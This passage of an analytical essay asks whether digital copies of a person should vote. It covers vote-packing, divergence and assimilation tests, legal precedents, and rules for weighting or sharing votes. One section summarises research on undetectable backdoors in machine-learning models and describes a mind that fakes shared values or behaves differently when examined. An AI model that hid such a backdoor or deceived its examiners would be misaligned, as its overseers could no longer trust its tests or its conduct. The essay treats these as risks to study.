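Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon assume that everyone votes and that officials can estimate σ, for example by checking a random sample of voters. Meir, Talmon and colleagues (2022), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout*, don't assume that everyone votes, and add virtual votes for the status quo. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* takes the more modest approach of limiting false identities, without expecting to eliminate them, and assessing statistically whether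 the result is correct. Ada's 511 to 510 victory would look doubtful if officials estimated that about 20 voters were packed copies.

These theories assume that extra voters are like false accounts, which have no interests of their own and can be deleted without harming anybody. That may not hold for copies. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon define safety by the wishes of the genuine voters alone, and Conitzer treats the extra ballots as belonging to the person who casts them. If Ada's copies are persons, each of them is a genuine voter, and a rule that cancels their influence overrules 21 people. The results can help a society neutralise extra votes, but not decide whether those votes should count.

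### When does gaming pay?

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) shows that even a small cost for each additional identity can avoid some of the negative results. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) shows that with two alternatives, the best rule picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows. If groups can share the cost of extra votes, that probability stays relatively low.

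A simplified rule shows why. Suppose that winning is worth 1,000 to each voter and an extra vote costs 10. If each vote raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point, an extra vote is worth 10 to the voter who buys it, so there is no profit in buying one. A lead of 50 votes then guarantees victory, and in a large electorate that is a small percentage. But supporters could share the cost, and Ada has 489 allies who might contribute. If 100 supporters do so, an extra vote is worth 1,000 to them as a group. To deter them, each vote must change the chance of winning by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point, and a side then needs a lead of 5,000 votes to be certain of winning.

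The same comparison between cost and benefit applies to a divergence test. Let *v* be the cost of making and testing one variant, *q* the share of variants that pass and stay loyal, and *d* the cost of each variant that Ada discards. Let *u* be the cost of keeping a successful copy until the election, π the chance of being caught, and *F* the fine per copy. Each qualifying, loyal copy then costs, on average,

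*C* = [*v* + (1 − *q*)*d*]/*q* + *u* + π*F*.

Gaming the test is profitable when *C*, the cost of a copy, is less than the value of a vote. If winning is worth 5,000 to Ada and takes 21 votes, each vote in the bloc is worth about 238 to her. With *v* = 1, *q* = 1%, *u* = 10 and no cost for discarding variants or getting caught, a copy costs 110, so the plan is profitable.

If Ada has to spend 10 on each discarded variant, *C* rises to 1,100 and the plan is no longer profitable. But if she gets better at designing variants and one in ten succeeds, *C* falls to 110. If discards are free and she has a 10% chance of being caught, a fine of about 1,300 per copy would be enough to deter her. The fine would have to rise with the expected gain, since a lineage that expects to benefit from many elections can afford to spend more on each copy.

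A fee or a longer test for every copy would also raise *C*, but it might deter honest copies before it deters Ada. Her votes are worth 238 each because she controls enough of them to change the result. An honest copy has one vote, which will probably never decide an election, so it may not register if registering costs 50.

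## Should copies vote once they share the community's values?

Ada's plans for beating a divergence test all need copies that look different from her but still vote with her. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* suggested testing copies for similarity to the rest of the population instead of difference from the original. Copies would get the vote after demonstrating that they had assimilated the population's values. One reply said only "No way THAT could go wrong...", and another described a mind that pretends to share those values.

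Nobody in the discussion defined "the community's values." A community that splits 510 to 490 over a river has no shared opinion about the river, but nearly everyone may agree that the losing side should accept the result.

### Opinions, allegiance and knowledge

An assimilation test could require copies to agree with most citizens on enough political questions. It could instead require them to accept the constitution's basic rules, such as regular elections and free speech, or to know facts about how the community works, such as what a mayor does.

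A test of knowledge would not prevent vote-packing. Ada's copies remember her civics lessons, so all 21 would pass immediately. The test might exclude some newly designed minds, but anyone who can build a mind can presumably teach it enough to pass.

A test of allegiance to the constitution would also fail to stop Ada from making copies to win a vote for a cleaner river, because she and her copies have no quarrel with the constitution. The test could keep out copies made to abolish elections, which would be a real benefit because later voters may have no way to reverse that result. If the constitution also forbade creating voters in order to win, officials would learn no more from testing the copies than from questioning Ada. A copy that sincerely accepted this rule would refuse to help her, but a new copy accepts whatever Ada accepted when she made it, and if she had accepted the rule, she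 would not have made copies to win.

Only a test of opinions could reduce vote-packing. The strictest test would require a copy to share the majority's opinion on every question, including the river. All of Ada's copies would fail, and no minority could become a majority by making copies.

The majority's copies would pass the strict test, however. Suppose that opponents of the river measure make 100 copies, which raises their lead from 510–490 to 610–490. For the measure to pass, 61 opponents would then have to change their minds instead of 11. The test therefore prevents copies from overturning a majority but lets them preserve one even after many of its original members have changed their minds. If officials include registered copies when they determine what most citizens think, each group of copies also helps set the standard that the next group must meet.

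Hardly any existing citizen could pass a strict test of opinions. Suppose that officials ask 50 questions, that 60% of citizens take the majority side on each, and that a citizen's answers are independent of each other. The average citizen would agree with the majority on 30 questions. With a pass mark of 40, about two citizens in 1,000 would pass. With a pass mark of 25, about 94% would pass, but if Ada passed, so would all 21 of her copies, however firmly they support the measure. Real opinions are correlated, so the true figures would be different. But a pass mark low enough for ordinary citizens would also be low enough for their copies, and Ada's views could be ordinary on everything except the river.

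### Requiring agreement and difference at once

The divergence and assimilation tests conflict, although a government might want to combine them, using the first to break up blocs and the second to keep out minds with alien values.

Suppose both tests use the same 100 yes-or-no questions. A copy passes the assimilation test if it sides with the majority on at least 80, and the divergence test if it differs from its original on at least 25. Let *s* be the number of questions on which the original sides with the majority, *y* the number on which the copy has since moved to the majority's side, and *x* the number on which it has moved away. The copy then agrees with the majority on *s* + *y* − *x* questions and differs from its original on *y* + *x*.

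| | Copy of a typical citizen | Copy of a dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Original sides with the majority | on 95 questions | on 55 questions |
| Assimilation test on the first day | passes | fails |
| Divergence test on the first day | fails | fails |
| Change needed to pass both | join the majority on all 5 disputed questions and leave it on exactly 20 others | join the majority on at least 25 of 45 disputed questions |

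The typical citizen's copy has to become less typical in order to vote, but if it departs from the majority once too often, it fails the assimilation test. If the pass mark for assimilation were 81 instead of 80, no set of answers would satisfy both tests.

The dissenter's copy can pass both tests by giving up 25 of its unpopular opinions, which makes it different enough from its original and similar enough to everyone else. If it instead changes its mind on 25 other questions, it passes the divergence test but fails the other, because it then agrees with the majority on only 30 questions. The copy must therefore give up more than half of its unpopular opinions to gain a vote, though its original may keep all 45 and vote for life.

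Requiring copies to share the community's values before they can vote burdens even copies that weren't made to pack the vote. If a dissenter makes one copy to share her workload, that copy's vote could change the result of only the closest elections, but the copy would still have to adopt the community's values to vote.

### Could a copy imitate the community's values?

The longer reply on *Ideas wanted* described a mind that has learned to answer exactly as a typical citizen would, while running a program hostile to the values it professes, in a form nobody could read. An examiner could base each question on the previous answers and still be unable to distinguish the mind from a typical citizen in any feasible amount of time. The commenter offered no proof that such a mind is possible.

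Nine years later, the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved something similar about classifiers, which are much simpler programs that sort inputs into categories. In their example from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The classifier does well on the bank's checks, but the firm has hidden a mechanism in it, called a backdoor. Using a secret key, the firm can slightly change any application to reverse the decision.

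"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The backdoor can also survive further training that adjusts the model's weights step by step.

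Another result shows that, for a few simple training methods, even an examiner who can read everything, including the weights and the training data, has no efficient way to tell a classifier with a backdoor from a clean one. This holds even if the dishonest trainer used the right method on the right data and tampered only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Most cryptographers accept assumptions of this sort, but nobody has proved them.

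The theorems show that passing every feasible test does not, in general, prove that nothing is hidden. They do not show that a digital mind could hide its values. A classifier performs one narrow task, while a copy would live among neighbours for years and have many occasions to reveal its values. Nor has anyone extended the stronger result to emulations. The theorems do help describe the danger more precisely than the commenter did. If a mind always answered as a typical citizen would, it would also cast typical votes, so its private hostility would not affect an election. But a mind with a backdoor could vote normally for years until whoever held the key used it. Even without cryptography, a mind that could tell an examination from ordinary life might behave differently in the two.

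The problem is much smaller for exact copies. At the moment of copying, the copy's file is identical to the original's, which a computer can easily check. An exact copy of Ada contains a hostile program only if Ada does, and Ada already votes without anyone having searched her mind. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a comparable remedy, in which the trainer proves that it correctly followed an agreed procedure. They think this could work when the trainer supplies only computing power, but that it is considerably harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise. Similarly, an electoral office could certify that someone had copied Ada and added nothing, but it would have far more trouble with an edited copy or a mind built to order.

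Officials may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this sometimes works, depending on the pattern of correct answers in the task rather than on the suspect model. But the question about the river, unlike whether a customer would repay a loan, has no correct answer to which officials could restore a copy. They would also be altering a person's mind without knowing whether it contained a backdoor.

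Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful about inspection. They expect that people will eventually be able to engineer and inspect the motivations of AIs well enough to obtain reliably loyal agents. They also imagine a digital mind that inspects private hardware with full access, reports only whether it found a crime and then discards its memories. Such an inspector could protect a copy's privacy during an assimilation test. But they recognise that hidden functions are a problem when they discuss "treaty bots", AIs that two rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. The arrangement fails if one side can hide a "Trojan horse" that the other cannot detect. They suggest that the less skilled side design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it. If an electoral office is less skilled than the companies that make minds, this remedy would have the government design the voters.

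### Should a state decide what voters must think?

Even if officials could read every copy's values perfectly, they would still have to choose which values qualify, and that choice can decide elections. Suppose 100 copies apply to join the 1,000 voters who split 510 to 490 against the river measure, and all 100 meet whichever test the state sets. The measure passes by 590 to 510 if the state admits only supporters, and fails by 610 to 490 if it admits only opponents.

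The commenter who complained about governments dictating how copies must differ from their originals was making the same objection to required disagreement. Requiring disagreement on a single issue has bizarre effects. If copies of Ada must oppose the river measure because she supports it, each one adds a vote against her position. If the measure were instead ahead by 510 to 490, an employer who disliked it could hire Ada and pay her to make 21 copies for the job, and the measure would lose by 511 to 510. A divergence test that covers many questions is less open to this objection.

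The Texas constitution once barred members of the armed forces who moved to the state during their service from voting there until they left the forces. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Carrington v. Rash* (1965), Texas defended this rule partly on the grounds that these newcomers might vote together. One of them, an Army sergeant, had bought a house in El Paso, where he lived with his wife and two children, ran a small business and paid property taxes. Texas conceded that he could have voted if he had not been a soldier.

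Texas feared a "takeover" of small towns near military bases. It suggested that a commander who disliked the local police or schools might influence his men's votes, and that soldiers might vote down local spending because they had no interest in the area's future. The Court held that a state may not deny the vote to genuine residents for fear of their political views. Texas could check whether soldiers really lived there and meant to stay, as it already did with students, hospital patients and civilian federal employees, but it could not presume that no soldier met those conditions.

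A military base whose commander tells his men how to vote is more like Ada and her 21 copies than most human cases are. Under the Court's reasoning, a state could ask whether a copy really lives in the community and intends to stay, but not whether it agrees with the majority or with Ada.

The comparison is inexact because the soldiers had opinions of their own before they met their commander, and the Army did not create them to win a school board election. But even if a state objects only to the manufacture of voters, a test of opinions would be a poor way to address it. The test would exclude a dissenter's copy made for ordinary work, and admit any number of copies that a majority faction made purely for their votes.

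Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the constitutional clause the majority relied on had never governed who may vote. He also argued that Texas could reasonably treat all these soldiers as transients, since nearly all of them were and sorting out the exceptions would be costly. A state that accepted this second argument might exclude every new copy on the ground that nearly all new copies vote as their originals do, which might well be true. The majority answered that officials could examine people one at a time. This works less well for copies, because all of Ada's copies would pass a residence test and the Court forbade testing voters' opinions.

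### Literacy tests

Even a test with right and wrong answers gives power to whoever marks it. Many American states once required voters to show they could read, and some also made them explain a passage of law. In the South, registrars commonly chose harder passages for Black applicants, or failed them whatever they answered, while approving white applicants.

In 1959, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld North Carolina's literacy test as written. As Harlan noted in his dissent in the Texas case, the Court also warned that a test "fair on its face" could be used to continue racial discrimination. Congress later concluded that reforming the tests was not enough, and in *Oregon v. Mitchell* (1970) the Court upheld a federal law that barred them in all state and national elections.

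An assimilation test would give officials more discretion than a literacy test did. A rejected applicant could show a judge that she can read a paragraph, but it would be much harder to prove that she shares a community's values. A government facing a close election would have a strong incentive to find that its opponents' copies had not yet assimilated. Literacy tests were abused, but an assimilation test need not be, since a commission could publish the questions and let an independent body mark the answers. However, the copies that failed would have the most reason to complain, and they would have no votes with which to change the test.

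### Why may immigrants have to pass a test?

The best reply to these objections is that democracies already examine newcomers. An immigrant who wants to become an American citizen normally has to show basic English, pass a test on the country's history and government, and swear an oath to support the constitution. The law also requires an attachment to the constitution's principles. Many other countries have similar tests and pledges, and most people who defend equal votes accept them. If a community may require this of adult immigrants, it is hard to see why it may not require the same of newly created minds.

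This is a good defence of testing copies for knowledge and allegiance, but Ada's copies would pass those tests. Only a test of shared values would exclude them, and the argument does not help to justify one. Examiners do not ask applicants for US citizenship whether they agree with most Americans about river pollution. After taking the oath, new citizens can join any lawful party, however unpopular, and campaign to amend the constitution they swore to support.

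Even for the milder tests, a copy's position differs from an immigrant's. An immigrant who fails a citizenship test usually remains a citizen of another country and may be able to vote there, but a copy that fails has no other country. Citizens by birth never take the test, though many might fail it. A copy of a naturalised citizen remembers studying for the test, passing it and taking the oath. Retesting that copy's knowledge would be pointless, though the state might still want it to take the oath in its own name.

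### Minds made to hold particular values

Another reason to examine copies, which does not apply to immigrants, is that someone who edits a copy or builds a new mind may be able to choose its values directly. An immigrant's parents could teach her their politics but could not make her keep them. When the state examines an edited or newly built mind, it is checking values that the maker may have chosen to gain votes, as well as opinions that the mind reached by itself.

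This argument doesn't apply to exact copies, because whatever Ada believes, she came to believe it in the usual way and the copy inherited it. For edited copies and custom-built minds, it supports examining where an opinion came from rather than what the opinion is. A law might withhold the vote from minds whose makers fixed their view of a current political question, whichever side the makers chose. That would treat supporters and opponents of the river measure alike, but it would still punish the mind for its maker's act, and the mind may hold the view as sincerely as anyone else.

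A sceptic could answer that human opinions are not so independent either. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* argued that democracy gives the powerful a reason to shape what voters believe, through the media and schools, so that the public consents to what they want. The objection has some merit, but a citizen who rejects 12 years of patriotic lessons still gets her vote, while a test of opinions would deny votes to the copies that resisted attempts to shape their views.

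Regulating makers before a mind exists would be fairer than an assimilation test. Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing AIs to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, although particular ways of doing it may be. They also think that society should prefer to create minds whose preferences, taken together, do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population, especially if the new minds will be powerful. A rule based on this view would aim at the same result as an assimilation test, but it would apply before any copy existed that could lose a vote. It would restrict what makers may produce and give every lawfully produced mind the ordinary right to vote.

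If humans become a small minority among digital minds, they will need lasting protection for their property and way of life. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a supermajority of digital minds with good lives who want to preserve that protection, uphold the institutions behind it and design later generations to do the same. Humans would then be safe because most voters wanted them to be, and nobody would need to limit anyone's vote.

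Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer minds so precisely that their consent is certain. Parents and schools routinely teach children to respect existing institutions, but genetically engineering an embryo to have that respect would be much more controversial, because it bypasses the child's own mind and will. They see two differences with digital minds. First, there may be no natural default for a new AI's preferences, so the programmer has to choose some, and it is reasonable to choose ones with good consequences. Second, an implanted preference might conflict with deeper parts of an engineered human's character, while a digital mind could be more unified, or could have the preference added so lightly that it caused no inner struggle.

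Neither difference holds for copies of someone who already exists. The obvious default is to leave the copy as it is, and a copy of Ada has a lifetime of memories and commitments that an implanted loyalty could contradict. If she had spent 20 years campaigning against the property system, a copy edited to cherish it would still remember her reasons for opposing it. The proposal is therefore much easier to defend for AIs that engineers design from nothing than for emulations and their copies.

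Letting copies vote once they share the community's values also comes close to vote-packing. Bostrom and Shulman warn that minds could be mass-produced to support any cause, and those values are one such cause. They also list government coercion to instil loyalty to existing authorities as a misuse of the power to alter minds. They need to distinguish loyalty to institutions from loyalty to whoever currently runs them. A mind that insists on free elections can still vote against the government, while a mind made to love the ruling party cannot do so sincerely. But people also vote on some institutions, such as the property system, and a supermajority that always voted to keep it would settle the question in advance for everyone else.

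As one safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto a later change to its values after seeing the effects. This could protect a worker whose employer wanted a more obedient copy, but it would not restrain Ada, who would approve any edit that kept her copies loyal. A mind designed from scratch has no earlier state to consult, so nobody could exercise the veto on behalf of the engineered supermajority. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making permanent choices too early, especially changes that might remove the will to reverse them. A generation of voters that wants to preserve its institutions, and builds its successors to want the same, could be making such a change.

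## Do rules that limit or share votes work better than tests?

Under a waiting period or a test, every copy that qualifies adds a vote. A shared-vote rule instead fixes the number of votes for a lineage (an original and its copies), so officials don't have to find out what a copy thinks or how much it has changed. Other rules let a lineage's votes grow more slowly than its membership, or restrict copying.

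### Dividing one vote

A commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed letting votes carry different weights. Everyone would start with the one vote they have now, and anyone who made a copy, "electronic or flesh", would divide their voting power with it, so the total would never change. The commenter added that if copies start with their original's opinions, the political landscape changes only when somebody changes their mind. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest that the creator of duplicates might have to share voting power with them, but they don't give the proportions.

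In the community that opposes the river measure by 510 to 490, Ada could make 21 copies or 21 million. She and her copies would share the one vote she already had, so the count would not change. To win, she would have to persuade 11 opponents to change sides.

How the vote is divided matters to the copies. Suppose each new copy receives half of its copier's remaining vote. Ada's first copy gets half a vote and her second gets a quarter. After Ada has made 21 copies, one at a time, she and her newest copy each hold about one two-millionth of a vote. The law could instead divide the vote equally among the lineage every time it grows, which would give each of the 22 members 1/22 of a vote. But the first copy would then have lost most of its half through decisions it did not make.

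Equal division also allows vote-packing inside the lineage. If one of Ada's 21 copies turns against the river measure, it holds 1/22 of a vote and its relatives hold 21/22. It can then make 21 copies of itself and raise its side to 22 of 43 shares. If a copier must instead split its own share evenly with each new copy, the dissenter can't gain this way, but the members who copy most often end up with the smallest shares.

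A mind whose vote has been halved *k* times holds 1/2^*k* of a vote. Ten halvings leave it with 1/1,024, and nothing it does afterwards will raise that share. Even if it has a different career and friends from its original and the opposite politics, it would need 1,023 equally small voters on its side to match one neighbour who had never copied herself. The neighbour's child gets a whole new vote at 18. If the commenter's "flesh" copies include children, the rule would treat both families alike. But a couple who shared their two votes equally with four children would leave everyone in the family with a third of a vote, which few human voters would accept.

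Keeping the total number of votes fixed doesn't prevent theft either. Suppose supporters of the river measure steal the files of 21 opponents who are digital minds, copy each one once, and edit the copies to support the measure. Each victim's vote is split equally with the edited copy, so the two halves cancel. The measure passes by 500.5 to 499.5, although no citizen has changed sides. To prevent this, the law could divide a vote only if its holder agreed to the copying. Copies made without consent would then need voting power from another source.

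### How one man cast 31 votes in Newark

Newark, Delaware, has already had to decide how many votes to allow one person who controls many voters. On 19 June 2018, the city held a referendum on borrowing $27.6 million for a stormwater park and other projects. Its charter gave votes to residents, property owners who lived elsewhere, and companies that owned property there. Shannon (2019) reported in *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* that each company had one vote, however much property it owned, but that someone who represented several companies could vote once for each. Chris Locke, an executive and lawyer at a development company, cast 31 votes. Another developer cast 10, and more than a dozen people voted more than once.

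Developers often set up a separate company for each project to limit their legal liability, so the extra votes were a by-product of ordinary business, as they would be if Ada made 21 copies to work with her. But according to Baker (2019), in *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections*, a homeowner could also deliberately gain a second vote by transferring the house to a new company, then voting once as a resident and once for the company. The company votes did not change the outcome. Delaware Public Media reported in *Newark bond debt referendum passes easily* that all four questions passed by at least two to one.

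In early 2019, Newark's city council voted unanimously to ask the state to change the city's charter. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 109* (2019), which became law that July, took away companies' right to vote in borrowing referendums. The new wording in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend the Charter of the City of Newark* limits each person to one vote, even if she owns several properties or qualifies as both a resident and an owner.

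Newark stopped counting companies and allowed one vote to each human who qualified as a city voter or personally owned property there, so it did not have to ask how long each company had existed or whether the companies had different interests. An outsider who held property only through a company could no longer vote in these referendums. The companies lost nothing, because a company has no opinions or welfare of its own. The same solution would treat Ada's copies like companies, even though each of them can suffer and can disagree with her. It would also exclude Ada, unless an emulation counts as human. Baker quoted the city's solicitor as telling the council that a natural person has "a heartbeat", and the act defines a natural person as a human being.

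Fenwick Island, a Delaware beach town with about 400 full-time residents, has let companies and trusts that own property vote in town elections since 2008. WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’* reported that they cast 109 votes in 2024, about a quarter of the total. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Delaware, which sued the town, says these votes exceeded the margin between one winner and the leading loser, according to Straight Arrow News' *Delaware has 2.1M corporations*.

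In May 2026, Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed the case, partly because each person and each company had exactly one vote. By that reasoning, a town that gave a vote to each of Ada's copies would be treating everybody equally. The town's mayor told WHYY that most of the entities are family trusts, and that owners who pay its taxes should have a say. Fenwick Island also has only about 800 properties, and an entity must own one to vote, so nobody can add voters there without limit, whereas a lineage of digital minds would need only more computers to add voters.

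The ACLU appealed, but Delaware's Supreme Court paused the case, as Bouthier reported in *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting* (2026). The pause gives lawmakers time to consider a constitutional amendment that would stop companies and other non-human entities from voting, according to CoastTV's *Delaware Supreme Court pauses Fenwick Island corporate voting lawsuit*. Lawmakers approved the amendment once in June 2026, and the next legislature must approve it again. Depending on how courts read "non-human", it could exclude digital minds before any exist.

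### Could copies share a vote without splitting it?

Commenters in other LessWrong discussions have suggested keeping the vote whole and letting the people involved decide who uses it. One commenter would treat the vote as an asset, like a house, that the original has to allocate before making a copy. If the original didn't do this and nobody knows which one is the original, the commenter thought the two should be able to agree on an equal split or a coin toss, because they have the same values and information.

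Somebody replied that the original and the copy might not agree. If Ada expected to wake up as the original, she may have assumed that the original would keep everything. Once the copy learns that it is the copy, it may decide that an equal split is fairer, and the original may attribute this to self-interest. Someone else pointed out that a contract signed before copying should bind both only if the law regards both as the person who signed it.

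Letting Ada allocate her vote freely would also make the vote easier to sell. An employer could pay her to make a copy, edit the copy to share the employer's opinions, and assign it her whole vote. The law could require her to give every copy an equal share, but then the vote would no longer be an asset she controls.

Another commenter compared copies to a married couple with a joint bank account. Either spouse may spend the money, and the law stays out of their arguments about it. A lineage would similarly receive one ballot, and one participant assumed that the copies would cast it by consensus. The commenter answered that the state need not care about consensus: the lineage votes once, and how it decides is its own problem, even if one copy has chained another up in the basement. (The courts might object to the chains for other reasons.)

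Giving each lineage one joint ballot would be easy to administer, but whoever controls the computer on which the others run would control the vote. Even if the lineage had to decide by secret internal vote, a minority would have no influence on the ballot. If a lineage of 22 splits 12 to 10 and each member casts 1/22 of a vote, the majority's side gains a net 1/11 of a vote, whereas a joint ballot would give it a whole vote.

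Some commenters would let copies that fall out file for something like a divorce and divide what they own, including their shared vote. Two copies would each leave with half a vote. Giving each a full vote would let Ada gain votes by making 21 copies and divorcing them all before the election. Joint ownership changes who controls the lineage's vote, but a copy that has become a different person still gets only a fraction of a vote.

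A copy could gain a larger share of the vote through inheritance, if the shares of relatives who ended passed to the survivors. Some rule like this seems necessary. If Ada gives half her vote to a copy she makes for an afternoon's work, and that share disappears when the copy ends, she will have 1/1,024 of a vote after ten such afternoons. If the share returns to her each time, she loses nothing. But inheritance would also reward each member of the group, however slightly, for the death of the others, and some members may own the hardware that their relatives need to stay alive. Minds that can live for centuries might also wait a very long time to inherit anything.

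### A share that grows with time

The cost of sharing falls most heavily on copies that have lived apart for decades. A law could therefore raise each member's share over the years until it reached a full vote. Suppose Ada makes *n* copies at once, all *n* + 1 minds start with equal shares of her vote, and each share rises in a straight line to 1 over 18 years. After *t* years, the lineage's total voting power is

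*V* = 1 + *nt*/18.

She needs more than 20 extra votes, so *nt* has to exceed 360. She can pass the measure after a little over 17 years with 21 copies, after one year with 361 copies, or after one month with 4,321 copies. In each case she pays for about 360 years of computing in total.

The growing share therefore has the same problem as the waiting period, since 21 patient and loyal copies still end up with 21 extra votes. It also lacks one of the waiting period's advantages. If copies had no vote for 18 years, Ada could not win in a month, however much she spent.

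If each copy's share grew slowly at first, Ada would need more copies to win quickly. With a total of 1 + *n*(*t*/18)², she would need 6,481 copies to win after a year and more than 930,000 to win after a month. But 21 copies would still be enough after 18 years, and an honest copy in a large lineage would hold less than half a vote for the first 12 years. The state could let shares grow with measured divergence instead of time, but Ada would then have a reason to fake divergence.

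### Square-root weights

A compromise is to give a lineage of *n* members √*n* votes. Ada's side has 489 other supporters, so her lineage needs more than 21 votes to beat 510 opponents. That takes 442 members, so she has to make 441 new copies, instead of the 21 she would need if each copy had a full vote. If her side were 200 votes behind, she would need 40,401 new copies instead of 201.

Square-root weights restrain one rich copier far better than they restrain a party, because a lineage's first copy adds more votes than any later one. A lineage of two has √2 votes, or about 1.41. If 49 supporters of the measure are digital minds and each makes one copy, they gain about 20.3 votes and win with only 49 new copies.

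Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, argued for such weights in 1946, when he considered how many votes each country should have in a world assembly. Suppose that each of a country's *N* citizens votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin, and that the country's delegate follows the majority. One citizen's vote changes the delegate's only if the other citizens split evenly. For large *N*, the chance of that is about

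√(2/(π*N*)).

A citizen's chance of deciding how their country's delegate votes is about 8% with 101 citizens and 0.8% with 10,001. Citizens of the larger country therefore have equal influence on the assembly only if their delegate has about ten times the power. If a delegate's power is proportional to the votes it holds, each country should have votes in proportion to the square root of its number of citizens.

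The argument requires citizens to vote independently, and new copies of Ada don't. If they always agree, they never split evenly, so no single copy's vote is ever decisive. Even moderate correlation changes the result. Suppose that on each issue some shared influence sets the chance that a member of the lineage votes yes, and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Any two members' votes then have a correlation of 1/3. If *N* is odd, the chance that the other members split evenly is 1/*N*. To give members of large and small lineages equal influence, the state would have to weight lineages in proportion to *N*, which amounts to one vote per copy.

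So Penrose's reasoning doesn't support square-root weights for lineages, and it can even favour Ada when applied to correlated copies. The better reason to use these weights is practical, since they make packing harder for a single lineage while giving a large lineage more say than one person.

### Weights discounted for similarity

Officials could instead give each lineage as many votes as its effective number of independent voters, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which never exceeds 1/*r*. Ada needs more than 21 votes, so no number of copies is enough unless *r* is below 1/21, or about 0.048.

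| Rule | Most votes the lineage can have | New copies Ada needs |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | no limit | 21 |
| Square root | no limit | 441 |
| Similarity discount, *r* = 0.5 | 2 | cannot win |
| Similarity discount, *r* = 0.04 | 25 | 126 |
| Similarity discount, *r* = 0.01 | 100 | 26 |
| Shared vote | 1 | cannot win |

A similarity discount is harder to exploit than a divergence test with a cut-off. The 41 copies could pass a divergence test with a cut-off of 0.5 by scoring just below it. Under the discount, Ada and those copies would have only about two votes between them.

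But her success now depends on how low a correlation she can fake. If her copies always support her on the river and toss a coin on 99 other measures, *r* is only about 0.01, and she needs only 26 copies. To stop her, officials would have to weight measures by their importance or calculate a separate discount for the river, and they would then once again have to ask copies how they intend to vote.

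The discount can also correct the worst result of dividing votes equally. Officials could set each member's weight at 1 divided by the sum of its correlations with everyone in the lineage, including its correlation of 1 with itself. If Ada and 20 copies always vote the same way, and a twenty-first copy votes independently of them, Ada and the 20 copies share one vote and the twenty-first copy has a whole vote.

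That copy's vote would still depend on its relatives' opinions. If Ada came to agree with it on everything, its weight would fall to one half, even though it had not changed its mind. Two human sisters who reach the same opinions each keep a full vote. A state that discounted only copies would have to explain why their agreement counts for less, and the best answer is that someone can manufacture agreement by copying. This answer is strong for copies made last week but much weaker for two minds that argued for 50 years before they agreed.

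Square-root weights and similarity discounts both require an accurate record of descent. If Ada can register 21 copies as unrelated immigrants, each one counts as a separate lineage and gets a full vote.

### Limiting the making of copies

Every kind of weighting takes voting power from minds that may have had no say in how many relatives they have. A state could instead restrict copying and give each lawful copy a full vote. The quotas and bonds that Shulman and Bostrom mention would mainly protect welfare systems from bankruptcy and do less to protect elections.

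Suppose every digital mind gets a permit to make one copy every 18 years. Ada can't pack the vote alone, but 21 supporters who each use their permit can. If people may sell their permits, she can buy them. The quota would also stop a firm from copying a good accountant 10,000 times, even if no one cared about the copies' votes.

A bond protects a copy by making its creator set aside money for its needs. If upkeep costs 1,000 a year and the bond has to cover 18 years, Ada must deposit 378,000 for 21 copies. She gets the money back if they support themselves, so she then loses only the interest, which at 3% is 11,340 in the first year. This would deter her if winning were worth 5,000, but not if it were worth a million. Someone who wanted just one copy as a colleague would have to deposit 18,000. Bonds therefore make copying a privilege of the rich, which is part of the objection to vote-packing.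 A bond is still better for the copy than a divided vote, because the copy keeps both its vote and its support.

Limits also need penalties for breaking them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest reducing the political power of copies made through illegal mass-replication, which would remove the reward for vote-packing. They also warn that people could create groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. Personal punishment would not deter such minds, so the law might have to target the group's goals or whoever created it.

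Ada's copies may well be such minds, since they remember agreeing to the plan. A court could thwart their goal by cancelling the river measure. But the 489 other supporters would lose too, and an opponent could defeat any popular measure by secretly copying a few of its supporters. Punishing Ada is fairer, if the court can show that she made the copies and that they didn't come from a file someone stole from her.

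The 2013 proposal that an illegal clone should take over its maker's property and rights is also a kind of shared-vote rule, in which the maker keeps no share. If Ada makes 21 illegal copies of herself, each gets 1/21 of her vote, and the count on the river stays at 490 to 510. The rule works even better against a thief. Someone who copies Ada's file without her consent loses their vote to the new copy, while Ada keeps hers, as she should when she didn't agree to be copied.

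One objection in *Ideas wanted* is that 100 clones might each receive too little to live on. This is a strong objection to dividing income but a weak one to dividing the vote, because people don't need voting power to survive. The law could divide the vote and guarantee each clone's upkeep separately. The commenter who proposed transferring a maker's rights to the new mind admitted that this doesn't help against someone who designs a servile mind, which could use its new rights exactly as its maker wished. The transfer would also give little to copies made by a company, since in most places companies have no vote to transfer.

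### Would anyone register a copy?

Officials can enforce these limits only if they know which minds exist. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including private computers, partly because someone could secretly create, imprison or mistreat a mind there. They also expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide. In the 2013 discussion, the commenter who predicted an underworld of illegal copies compared licensing to copyright, which already restricts the copying of software. The commenter thought a government could enforce licences for copying minds only by eliminating free software and any hardware outside its control.

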